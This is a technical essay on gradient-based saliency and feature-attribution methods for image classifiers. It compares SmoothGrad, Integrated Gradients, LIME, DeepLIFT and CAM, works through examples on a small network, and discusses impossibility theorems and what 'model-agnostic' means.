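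This is only indirect evidence about saliency maps. The analysis applies to networks with random starting weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. The analysis also compares typical inputs, whereas a photograph and a barely altered copy of it would be much more alike and share many more active paths.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed a picture into a slightly noisy copy that looked the same to a person, and recorded a trained Inception v3 network's derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The derivatives fluctuated strongly, although the network classified every picture correctly. This is only one pixel in one picture, but it shows that the gradient can change when nothing visible does. Smilkov and colleagues also allow that the scattered pixels in a noisy saliency map may really be central to the network's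 decision, which would make the map accurate.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, worked out what an unstable gradient implies for someone who relies on it. They start with all the functions the model could be, given its output at one input x, then keep only those that also match its gradient at x. The gradient is informative if the remaining functions allow fewer combinations of predictions on other, randomly drawn inputs.

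For the set of all differentiable functions, the gradient is never informative. One can bend any function within a tiny neighbourhood of x to give it the required gradient there, without changing its values at the other sampled inputs. The result still holds if the functions can only be so steep. Gradients become informative only if there is also a limit on how fast they can change. The theorem assumes that the user knows nothing else about the model, and a particular trained network may be much smoother than the worst function in the set. Günther and colleagues proved their results for tabular data and left the consequences for images to future work.

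### Gradient times input

The simplest modification multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel:

R_i = x_i ∂S/∂x_i

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on the problem of zero gradients, describes the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order Taylor estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The product estimates how much of the score a pixel accounts for, whereas the gradient alone measures how sensitive the score is to that pixel.

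In the small network, the result is (1, 8, 0, 0). Turning the pixels black one at a time lowers the score by 1, 5, 0 and 0, so the method ranks the pixels correctly but overestimates the effect of pixel 2. The four values add up to the whole score, 9, because the network has no biases. With biases, the products generally don't add up to the score.

Pixel 3 receives 0, although its darkness supports class S. Smilkov and colleagues point out that this happens to every pixel with the value 0. If black is encoded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. They also note that the multiplication makes maps look sharper, and that some of this sharpness may come from the photograph, since an edge in the photograph produces an edge in the product even where the gradient has none.

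For f at x = 2 the product is 2 × 0 = 0, so multiplying by the input does nothing about saturation.

Ancona and colleagues use this multiplication to distinguish local from global in a different way. They call the plain gradient a local attribution because it describes infinitesimal changes, and use "global" for methods that estimate a feature's effect relative to a baseline, even though these also explain one picture at a time. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts their definitions, notes that they differ from other usage, and recommends comparing the two kinds of attribution separately. One paper may therefore call Integrated Gradients local and another call it global without disagreeing.

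### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues addressed the noise by averaging. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the picture n times, computes a gradient map M_c for each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε), where each ε is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

They recommend a σ of 10 to 20 percent of the range between the picture's darkest and brightest values. Using more than 50 samples made little visible difference.

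Averaging the gradients over the noise gives the same result as averaging the scores and then taking the gradient. With signed gradients, SmoothGrad is therefore the gradient of a blurred version of the network, without its sharp local bends. It measures the average slope over noisy copies of the picture, while the plain gradient measures the slope at the picture itself. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the plain gradient as being as local as possible and SmoothGrad as slightly less local.

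For f at x = 2, the slope is 1 when the noise pushes the input below 1 and 0 otherwise. With a standard deviation of 1, this happens in about 16 percent of the samples, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.16. This is above zero, but the noise is very strong. If the inputs range from 0 to 2, the recommended noise has a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.4, and the result is at most 0.006. With its usual settings, SmoothGrad reduces noise in the saliency map but does little about saturation when the flat stretch is wide.

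In a random sample of 200 pictures, Smilkov and colleagues found SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient or Integrated Gradients maps. They judged this by eye, since there is no known correct map to compare with. If the network depends on scattered pixels, smoothing makes the map easier to read but less accurate.

The noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. For example, a black pixel becomes darker than black in half of the samples. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such out-of-range samples add further noise to nearly every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion of up to 12.62 percent. The version in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* avoids the problem by keeping each noisy picture within the valid range.

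### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. The user chooses a baseline x′, which for object recognition is often a black image. The method follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual picture, averages each pixel's derivative along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

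Programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line. For f at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and x changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the increase in f.

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions of all the pixels always add up to S(x) − S(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It implies Sensitivity(a), because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must receive the entire difference in output.

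They also list other axioms, meaning properties that they think an attribution method should have:

- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions.
- Sensitivity(b), also called dummy: a feature that never affects the output must get zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs.

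Plain gradients satisfy these three but not completeness. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) presents DeepLIFT, which also compares the input with a reference, and does so at every hidden unit. This lets it assign importance where the gradient is zero. However, Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function.

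An earlier economics theorem about dividing a project's cost among its users shows that a method satisfies completeness and the three other axioms only if it integrates gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. Among single paths, only the straight line always treats interchangeable features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) continues this search for sets of axioms that only one method satisfies.

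The axioms do not settle every case. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x_1, x_2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x_1, because x_1 is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Another method averages over paths that change one feature at a time and assigns one half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

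The baseline matters even more. In the small network, a black baseline of (0, 0, 0, 0) gives the attributions (1, 8, 0, 0), so pixel 2 gets nearly all the credit and the dark pixel 3 gets none. A bright baseline of (2, 2, 2, 2) gives (−1, 0, 6, 0). Pixel 2 now gets no credit because it is as bright as the baseline, and pixel 3 gets the most because it is darker. Both sets are complete, because the first adds up to 9 − 0 and the second to 9 − 4. The gradient is (1, 4, −3, 0) at every point between the picture and either baseline, so the two sets differ only because of the user's choice of baseline.

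### One approximation, different neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common methods each find the linear function that best matches the network over a neighbourhood, meaning some set of altered inputs around x. The table describes the neighbourhoods of six of these methods, including LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs.

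| Method | Altered pictures in the neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The picture plus Gaussian noise, as the noise shrinks to nothing |
| SmoothGrad | The picture plus Gaussian noise of a fixed size |
| Gradient times input | The picture dimmed by a factor ever closer to 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | The picture dimmed by any factor from 0 to 1 |
| Occlusion | The picture with one feature set to 0 |
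| LIME | The picture with random sets of features set to 0 |

SmoothGrad averages the network's gradient over noisy copies of a picture x. This average gives the weights w of the linear function that best matches the network's gradient across those copies, where the best match minimises the average of ‖∇S(x + ε) − w‖². The mean of a set of vectors is the vector with the smallest average squared distance from them, so the best w is the average gradient. Without noise, w is just the gradient at x.

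Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If the network is not linear, an explanation that fits it well in one neighbourhood always fits it badly in some other. For example, a slope of 0 describes f perfectly above 1 but is wrong everywhere below 1.

This explains at least some of the disagreement between methods, and it affects how to test them. Han and colleagues trained networks to predict life expectancy from data about countries, and late payment from data about loan applicants. They altered the features that each method had ranked lowest and checked whether the output stayed the same. LIME, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when Gaussian noise was added. Each time, the methods that did best were those whose neighbourhood resembled the alteration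 used in the test. Han and colleagues used no images in these experiments, and their framework does not include Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT.

Han and colleagues' advice on which method to choose is more debatable. They require that, if a model is linear, the method recover it exactly. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad pass because they return the weights. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fail because they return each weight multiplied by its input, so Han and colleagues recommend removing the multiplication. But someone who wants to know where the capital in Ancona's example came from needs the product rather than the weight. The requirement therefore favours methods that measure sensitivity over those that measure contribution.

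### What the impossibility theorem covers

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about attribution methods that are both complete and linear. These include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The result doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete, since in the small network its entries add up to 2 rather than to the score of 9. Later authors sometimes describe the result too broadly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), for example, summarises it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

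In the theorem, a user wants to know how the model behaves when one feature changes within a fixed distance of its current value, for instance whether the output rises or falls. The user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two possible behaviours. Bilodeau and colleagues measure how often the user decides correctly in the worst case, over all models that show either behaviour. If the attribution method is complete and linear, the user does no better in the worst case than random guessing.

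The reason is easy to see with a single input. Completeness then forces the attribution to equal the output at x minus the output at the baseline, whatever the function does in between. Take x = 2 and a baseline of 0:

| Function | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 |
| x/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 1 | −1 |

Integrated Gradients gives all three functions an attribution of 1. But near x = 2 the first is flat, the second rises and the third falls, so the plain gradient distinguishes them. The general proof similarly fixes the model's behaviour near x and changes it far from x to give the attribution any desired value.

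The proof requires a set of possible models rich enough to allow such adjustments, and ReLU networks of moderate size meet this requirement. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show that a method fails on typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues considered the functions axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. For some baselines, any complete and linear attribution at x = 1 differs in sign from the slope in 25 to 50 percent of cases.

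They also show that the plain gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough. How small depends on the network, since a function can be flat at x and climb steeply right beside it. This is consistent with the result of Günther and colleagues. The gradient describes the effect of sufficiently small changes, but without a limit on how fast it varies, the user can't tell which changes are small enough.

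The experiments favoured the gradient less than the theory did. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range, and compared the effects with the attributions. On the five tabular datasets, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than chance, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP were mostly close to chance. On the three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10), all the methods were close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simpler, so their gradients remained valid over a longer distance.

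This result seriously undermines reading a gradient map pixel by pixel. It is weaker evidence against reading whole regions, because the test compared ten individual pixels per picture, and a group of bright pixels could be informative even if their individual values are not.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of changing the features in question and running the model. In their example, a user wants to know whether a model responds to a watermark of ten pixels. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a response of more than 1 percent to a 5 percent change in the pixels more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms.

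## What "model-agnostic" means and whether gradient maps qualify

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing some pixels and running the model again, which requires access only to the model's inputs and outputs. Computing a gradient map normally also requires a backward pass through the model's weights. Authors disagree about whether this makes gradient maps model-specific.

Das and Rad (2020) classify 29 methods in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* and list gradient saliency maps as local, backpropagation-based, post-hoc (applied to a model after training) and model-agnostic. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* reserves "model-agnostic" for methods such as LIME and SHAP, which alter the picture and observe the output, and calls Integrated Gradients model-specific. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (Oliva and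 Lago-Fernández, 2026) and *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) also treat gradient methods as model-specific. The abstract of *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives Grad-CAM as an example of a model-agnostic method, but the survey's taxonomy lists it as model-specific.

Das and Rad's table lists all 23 post-hoc methods as model-agnostic and all 6 methods built into a model as model-specific, so the label adds no information beyond whether a method is post-hoc.

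### Three definitions

Much of the disagreement comes from three different meanings of the term:

- **Black-box access:** the method only needs to submit inputs and read outputs.
- **Any differentiable model:** the same procedure works, without changes, on every model whose output has a useful derivative with respect to its input.
- **Implementation invariance:** the map depends only on the function that the model computes, as the axiom of that name requires.

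| Method | Needs only black-box access | Works on any differentiable model | Depends only on the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain gradient | Only with very many queries | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | No | No | No |
| CAM (class activation mapping) | No | No | No |

### Black-box access

The best argument for this definition is that people who need an explanation often can't see inside the model. Das and Rad point out that many companies offer models only through an API, an interface that accepts an input and returns a result. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, add that some systems combine several models, only some of which can be inspected. An outside auditor of such a system can't use a method that needs the weights, however many architectures the method supports.

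The auditor could still estimate the gradient by changing one number in the picture at a time. A 224-by-224-pixel colour picture would take 150,529 queries, one for the original and one for each number. At a hundred queries per second, one map would take about 25 minutes.

Rounding can also make the estimated derivative wrong. In the small network, brightening pixel 2 by 0.01 raises the probability of class S from 0.98201 to 0.98236. An API that rounds to three decimals returns 0.982 both times, so the estimated derivative is zero. A larger step would produce a visible change, but it might cross a point where the slope changes. If the API returns only the predicted label, almost no small step changes the output.

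Methods designed for black-box access usually alter whole regions instead of single pixels. RISE, for example, covers the picture with random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class's score high. According to Cooper and colleagues, RISE used 8,000 masks for ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. Their method, HiPe, first alters large overlapping regions and then subdivides only those that affect the output most. They report that HiPe is more than 20 times faster than earlier model-agnostic methods.

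However, Cooper and colleagues do not apply their definition consistently. Their list of model-agnostic methods includes Extremal Perturbation, which finds the best mask by gradient descent and so normally requires derivatives from inside the network.

### LIME

The best-known black-box method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. For a picture, it works as follows:

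1. Divide the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of patches removed.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output for the chosen class.
4. Give each copy a weight according to its similarity to the original.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, that predicts the output from which patches are present. Its coefficients are the explanation.

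Das and Rad write the result as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model to explain, G is the set of simple models available to LIME, and π_x weights each copy by its similarity to x. L measures how badly g approximates f on the weighted copies, and Ω(g) penalizes the complexity of g.

In the small network, each of the four pixels can serve as a patch, with removed pixels set to black. This gives 16 combinations of present and removed pixels. With equal weights and no penalty, the best linear fit to the score S has the coefficients (2.25, 6.25, 0, 0.25). Pixel 3 gets zero because it is already black. Pixel 4 gets a small positive value because it raises the score when pixels 1 and 2 are both black. The plain gradient gives pixel 4 zero because it has no effect in the original picture.

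If removed pixels take the value 1 (grey) instead of 0, the coefficients become (0, 4, 3, 0). Pixel 1 loses all its credit because it already has the value 1, and pixel 3 gains credit because its darkness now counts as a feature. Khadka and colleagues criticise model-agnostic methods because the results can depend heavily on the choice of patches and what replaces them. LIME requires no information about the model's structure, but the user has to make these choices.

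LIME also works on models without useful derivatives. A random forest, for example, averages the outputs of many decision trees, each of which compares one feature after another with a threshold. The forest's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a plain gradient map would be blank. Removing a patch can move several features across their thresholds, and LIME measures how the output changes.

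### Gradients for a model that has none

For a classifier g that outputs only a label, Baehrens and colleagues differentiate a smooth imitation of it.

They take a set of examples x_i, let g label them, and place a bell-shaped bump at each one:

k(z) = exp(−‖z‖² / 2σ²)

The imitation's probability for class c at a point x is the share of the bumps' total height that comes from examples with that label:

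p(c | x) = Σ k(x − x_i) over examples labelled c / Σ k(x − x_i) over all examples

The imitation of g is a Parzen window classifier. Its only setting is the width σ, and Baehrens and colleagues chose the value for which the imitation's labels matched g's as often as possible. They can generate as many examples as they want, because g can label them.

One test used measurements of 150 iris flowers and a nearest-neighbour classifier to separate the species versicolor from setosa and virginica. The classifier gives a flower the most common label among the four most similar training flowers. The gradients showed that setosa flowers were not classified as versicolor because their petals were smaller, and that virginica flowers were not because their petals were larger. A global ranking of features would have shown only that petal size matters.

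In another test, a support vector machine distinguished handwritten twos from eights in pictures of 16 by 16 pixels. The imitation's labels differed from the machine's on only 2 percent of the test pictures. For many twos, the gradient highlighted the strokes that would turn the digit into an eight.

The imitation can match the classifier's labels and still have the wrong slope. For example, a classifier with one input might output class 0 below x = 1 and class 1 above it. An imitation with one bump of width σ at x = 0 and another at x = 2 gives the same labels for any σ, but its slope at the boundary is 0.5 if σ = 1 and 0.125 if σ = 2. The labels don't determine the size of the gradient, so part of the explanation comes from the imitation.

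Baehrens and colleagues accept that if two classifiers agree on all the labels, their explanations are exactly equal. The method therefore depends even less on the implementation than a plain gradient does, but it can't show that one classifier was nearly certain and the other almost undecided. The researchers also warn that fitting an imitation requires care when the classifier has many inputs. Their digit images had 256 pixels each, far fewer than the photographs in ImageNet.

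### Where LIME and SmoothGrad coincide

Gradient methods and black-box methods can measure the same thing. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gives the same result on average as C-LIME, their version of the black-box method LIME.

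C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of removing patches. It fits only linear models, gives every copy the same weight and has no complexity penalty. If both methods use noise with variance σ² for each input, each method's expected value for input i is

cov(f(a), a_i) / σ²

where a is the noisy copy and f(a) is the model's output for it. For C-LIME, this is the usual slope of a regression line, the covariance divided by the variance. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, a theorem that turns the average gradient under Gaussian noise into a covariance.

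For example, for the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the discussion of saturation, SmoothGrad gives about 0.16 at x = 2 with noise of standard deviation 1. By the theorem, a regression line fitted to the outputs for many noisy copies of x has the same slope, and fitting it takes no derivatives. SmoothGrad therefore needs the weights only because it computes its map from gradients, and the same map can be estimated from the model's inputs and outputs.

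Stein's lemma requires a function without jumps, so the equality fails for a random forest. For example, if the forest's output jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1, SmoothGrad gives 0 at x = 2 because every gradient it averages is zero, while C-LIME gives a slope of about 0.24.

The two methods also differ in how many samples they need. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a number of samples proportional to ln d is enough for SmoothGrad, and one proportional to d ln d is enough for C-LIME, where d is the number of inputs. The difference makes sense, since each of SmoothGrad's backward passes returns d derivatives, while each of C-LIME's queries returns a single output. For a photograph with 150,528 numbers, C-LIME has to find that many slopes and a constant, which takes at least 150,529 queries, as many as estimating the plain gradient. LIME avoids this by using a few dozen patches instead of pixels.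 In experiments with synthetic data and data from online shopping and finance, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both needed far fewer samples than the theory predicts, and SmoothGrad still converged faster.

### Any differentiable model

Das and Rad justify their label by saying that most post-hoc methods work on any network architecture. This is largely correct for plain gradient maps. The four lines of PyTorch in the second section don't refer to convolutions, so they also run on a vision transformer, a network that divides the picture into patches, typically 196, and repeatedly combines information from all of them through self-attention. Each step in the transformer is differentiable, so the backward pass reaches the pixels and produces a map of the usual size.

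Many methods related to the plain gradient map apply to fewer kinds of models. Guided backpropagation changes the backward rule for the ReLU, so it changes nothing in a network without ReLUs. DeepLIFT needs a suitable rule for each kind of operation.

Cooper and colleagues expect a model-agnostic method to work on any type of model. The plain gradient does not, and random forests are the clearest counterexample. "Architecture-agnostic" would be a more accurate label, since it means only that the method works across different designs of differentiable network.

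Even this narrower label doesn't fit CAM, which Das and Rad also list as model-agnostic. CAM requires a network that averages each feature map of the last convolutional layer into a single number and then computes the class scores with one fully connected layer. The map for class c is

M_c = Σ_k w_kc A_k

where A_k is feature map k and w_kc is its weight in the score for c. Khadka and colleagues list ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 as networks with such a final stage. VGG networks have several fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, so there is no single weight that links a feature map to a class. Someone who wants to use CAM on a VGG network has to replace these layers and train the network again.

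Elsewhere in their survey, Das and Rad define methods that depend on the model's architecture as intrinsic, and say that most intrinsic methods are model-specific. Their label for CAM therefore looks like a mistake, but their label for gradient maps is defensible.

### Same function, same map

Implementation invariance is the most theoretical of the three definitions. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the requirement by pointing out that many networks have more weights than they need, so two different sets of weights can produce the same function. Training might arrive at either set, depending on the random starting weights, and they think the explanation should be the same in both cases.

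For example, suppose we double both weights of filter A in the small network, so that the value a doubles for every picture. Halving a's weights in the last layer, from 3 to 1.5 for S and from 1 to 0.5 for T, restores both scores. The network now has different weights but computes the same function, with the same gradient (1, 4, −3, 0).

This holds in general because a derivative is a property of a function. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of the intermediate steps, and the product is the same for every correct way of dividing the function into steps. DeepLIFT replaces these derivatives with ratios of changes between a baseline and the actual input, and such ratios don't combine as reliably. Consider two ways to write the same function of two inputs:

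- Network 1: ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2))
- Network 2: ReLU(ReLU(x_1 − 1) − ReLU(x_2))

Both networks output 1 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0). In network 1, the last ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, a ratio of one half. In network 2, the last ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1. DeepLIFT's basic rule therefore gives the attributions (1.5, −0.5) for network 1 and (2, −1) for network 2, although the gradient is (1, −1) for both.

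Plain gradients pass this test only if "the function" means the output that the researcher differentiates. Two networks can give identical probabilities for every picture and still have different gradient maps of their scores, because of the score shifts that Srinivas and Fleuret describe.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. The experiment altered the network's scores without changing its probabilities, then applied Grad-CAM to locate a football in a photograph. The maps computed from the scores were strongly distorted and highlighted the upper left corner, while those computed from the probabilities stayed the same. Someone with access to the weights could use this trick to hide what a classifier depends on, and comparing its predictions would not reveal the change.

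Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients to interpret classifiers. A simple alternative is to take the gradient of the difference between two scores, since anything added to both cancels out. In the small network, the gradient of S − T is (0, 2, −2, 0) with or without an added function. S − T also equals the logarithm of P_S/P_T, so black-box access to the probabilities is enough to calculate it. The probabilities aren't enough to recover S and T separately, or their gradients.

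Implementation invariance also guarantees nothing for models that compute only nearly the same function, which is the usual case in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret add a wave ε sin(mx) to the loss, which changes the loss by at most ε but can change each derivative by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while a derivative can change by 10. Switching from scores to probabilities or losses removes the problem of functions added to the scores, but it doesn't prevent these large changes in the gradient.

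### Hidden layers belong to the implementation

Gradient saliency maps are often described as model-agnostic and as applicable to hidden layers. These claims conflict if "model-agnostic" means implementation-invariant, so that a map depends only on the function from pictures to scores. That function doesn't determine which hidden units a network has, so a map of the hidden units can't depend on it alone.

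Rescaling filter A shows this. The derivative of S with respect to a falls from 3 to 1.5, although the network still computes the same function. Multiplying each unit's derivative by its value removes this difference, since 3 × 2 and 1.5 × 4 are both 6, but it doesn't work for every change. Suppose we add two more copies of filter B, with weights of +5 and −5 in the score S and 0 in T. Their effects cancel for every picture, so the scores and the pixel gradients stay the same. But the hidden layer now has two more units with a value of 3 and derivatives of +5 and −5, and their products, 15 and −15, are larger in size than any other unit's.

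*Explaining Explanations* (2020) makes the same point about a method that detects interactions between inputs by examining a network's first layer. Two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers, so the method can give different results for them. The paper treats this as a defect because the results may reflect unimportant details of the network's structure. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022), which extends Integrated Gradients to hidden units, accepts that an attribution method may also depend on the implementation.

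Which view is right depends on the question. A loan applicant who wants to know how the decision depends on their income doesn't need to know how the hidden units are arranged. An engineer who wants to remove unnecessary filters, or find where in a network the evidence for a class arises, needs a method that takes the implementation into account. Khadka and colleagues also see a practical advantage in hidden layers, because setting a hidden unit to zero naturally represents the absence of activation, whereas there is no equally natural way to remove part of a picture.

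Of the two uses of gradients on hidden layers, the derivative of a hidden unit with respect to the pixels comes closer to invariance. It depends only on the function the unit computes, so rewriting the layers below does not change it as long as the unit's value stays the same for every picture. The derivative of the class score with respect to a unit depends on how the layers above use that unit and on which other units carry the same information. In both cases, the researcher first has to choose a unit, which exists only in that particular network.

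Black-box access also rules out hidden layers, because an API doesn't return their values. The full description is therefore consistent only if "model-agnostic" means that the method works on any differentiable network. The same backward pass can then produce a hidden-layer map for a convolutional network or a transformer. But a finding about channel 37 in one trained network doesn't apply to channel 37 in another, so a researcher who retrains a network from a new random start has to identify the units again.

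## Tracing a hidden unit back to the image

To find out which pixels affect a hidden unit, researchers differentiate the unit with respect to the pixels. The steps are the same as for a class score, except that the backward pass starts at the unit, so the layers above it play no part. For a VGG network in PyTorch, the code is:

```python
image.requires_grad_()
hidden = model.features[:n](image)     # run only the first n steps
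g, = torch.autograd.grad(hidden[0, k, i, j], image)
```

Here k is the channel, and i and j give the unit's position in the feature map.

In the small network with the picture (1, 2, 0, 1), the second unit of channel A computes ReLU(x_2 − x_3) = 2, and its gradient is (0, 1, −1, 0). The first unit of channel B adds pixels 1 and 2, so its gradient is (1, 1, 0, 0). The gradient of the class score S is three times the A unit's gradient plus the B unit's gradient, which is (1, 4, −3, 0). By the chain rule, the gradient of a class score is a weighted sum of the gradients of the units in a hidden layer if every path from the pixels to the score passes through that layer.

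Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the decisions of game-playing networks in a similar way. They select the units in the last hidden layer that account for 90 percent of the relevance to the output, compute a separate input map for each, and add up the values over objects such as the ball and the paddle in Pong. Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output's value over the units below, layer by layer, while keeping the total constant. They repeat their key results with plain gradients and SmoothGrad.

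### What a unit's map leaves open

The gradient (0, 1, −1, 0) means that, in this picture, slightly brightening pixel 2 or darkening pixel 3 raises the unit's value. The same unit may have a different gradient in another picture. For example, the first unit of channel A has a value of −1 before the ReLU here, so it outputs 0 and its gradient is (0, 0, 0, 0), but it would respond to a picture in which pixel 1 is brighter than pixel 2. Differentiating the value before the ReLU avoids the blank map and gives (1, −1, 0, 0).

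The map also doesn't show whether the unit affects the decision. The second unit of channel B has the value 2 and the gradient (0, 1, 1, 0), but max pooling discards it and keeps the 3 at the first position. The unit therefore responds to the picture but has no influence on either class score. Discovering this takes a separate derivative. Beylier and colleagues similarly warn that their maps can't establish whether an agent functionally uses the highlighted features, so they also changed the games, for example by recolouring the bricks in Breakout, and observed how the agents played.

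A single map also does not show what the unit detects in general. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to the faces of cats and foxes but also to car bodies. The unit's map for a photograph of a cat might highlight the face, but it would not show that the unit also responds to cars. To find that out, a researcher would have to compare maps from many pictures, including some of cars.

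### Building an image instead of marking one

Activation maximisation, the search that Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, builds a new image for a unit, whereas a gradient map marks pixels in an existing one. They write the goal as

x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h(x) is the unit's activation and ρ is a fixed length for the image, the square root of its summed squared pixel values. Without this limit, the search could often keep raising the activation just by increasing the contrast. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after each step to the average length of the images in their dataset.

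For the second unit of channel A, with ρ set to the length of the example picture (√6), the result is (0, 1.73, −1.73, 0), which raises the unit's activation from 2 to 3.46. The pattern matches the gradient because this unit is linear wherever it is active. In deeper layers, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the final image may not resemble any single gradient map.

Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starting images per unit, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern, even in the third layer. They fed the patterns back into the network and found that each mostly activated its own unit. Their networks were small, though. According to *Feature Visualization*, an unrestricted search in a large convolutional network produces an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns. This seems to be partly because pooling and strided convolutions (which skip positions)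 create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

Researchers therefore restrict the search. They may penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the image slightly before each step so that only robust patterns remain. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several of these restrictions in a tool that works on every layer. Stronger restrictions give more natural-looking images, but make it harder to tell which parts come from the network and which from the restrictions.

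One synthetic image can be as misleading as one map. In *Feature Visualization*, the image for a GoogLeNet unit contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When the search had to produce several different images for the same unit, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The unit responded mostly to fur texture, and one photograph that activated it showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

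### How much of its receptive field a unit uses

A unit's gradient is exactly zero outside its receptive field. With n convolutional layers of k-by-k filters that move one position at a time, this field is 1 + n(k − 1) pixels wide. But the pixels inside it don't all affect the unit equally. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), Luo, Li and colleagues call the whole region the theoretical receptive field and the part with a non-negligible effect the effective receptive field.

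The terms are not standard. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses "effective receptive field" for everything in the image that can influence a unit, which Luo and colleagues call the theoretical receptive field.

Luo and colleagues measured the effective field by running the backward pass from the central unit of the top layer to the pixels. Because the result depends on the input, they averaged it over repeated runs.

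The centre of the receptive field has the most influence because more paths lead from it to the unit. For example, if the input is a single row of pixels and there are four layers, each with the filter (1, 1) and no ReLU, the top unit depends on five pixels, which have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths to it. Since every weight is 1, these numbers are also the top unit's derivatives with respect to those pixels. With more layers, the numbers approach a bell curve. If the weights are random with a mean of zero, the average gradient is zero, but its variance across the pixels has the same bell shape.

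With equal weights, the standard deviation of the curve is

√(n(k² − 1)/12)

With 6 layers of 3-by-3 filters, the effective receptive field has a standard deviation of 2 pixels, while the theoretical field is 13 pixels wide. With 24 layers, the standard deviation is 4 pixels and the theoretical field is 49 pixels wide. The effective width grows with the square root of the number of layers, n, so its share of the theoretical width shrinks as 1/√n.

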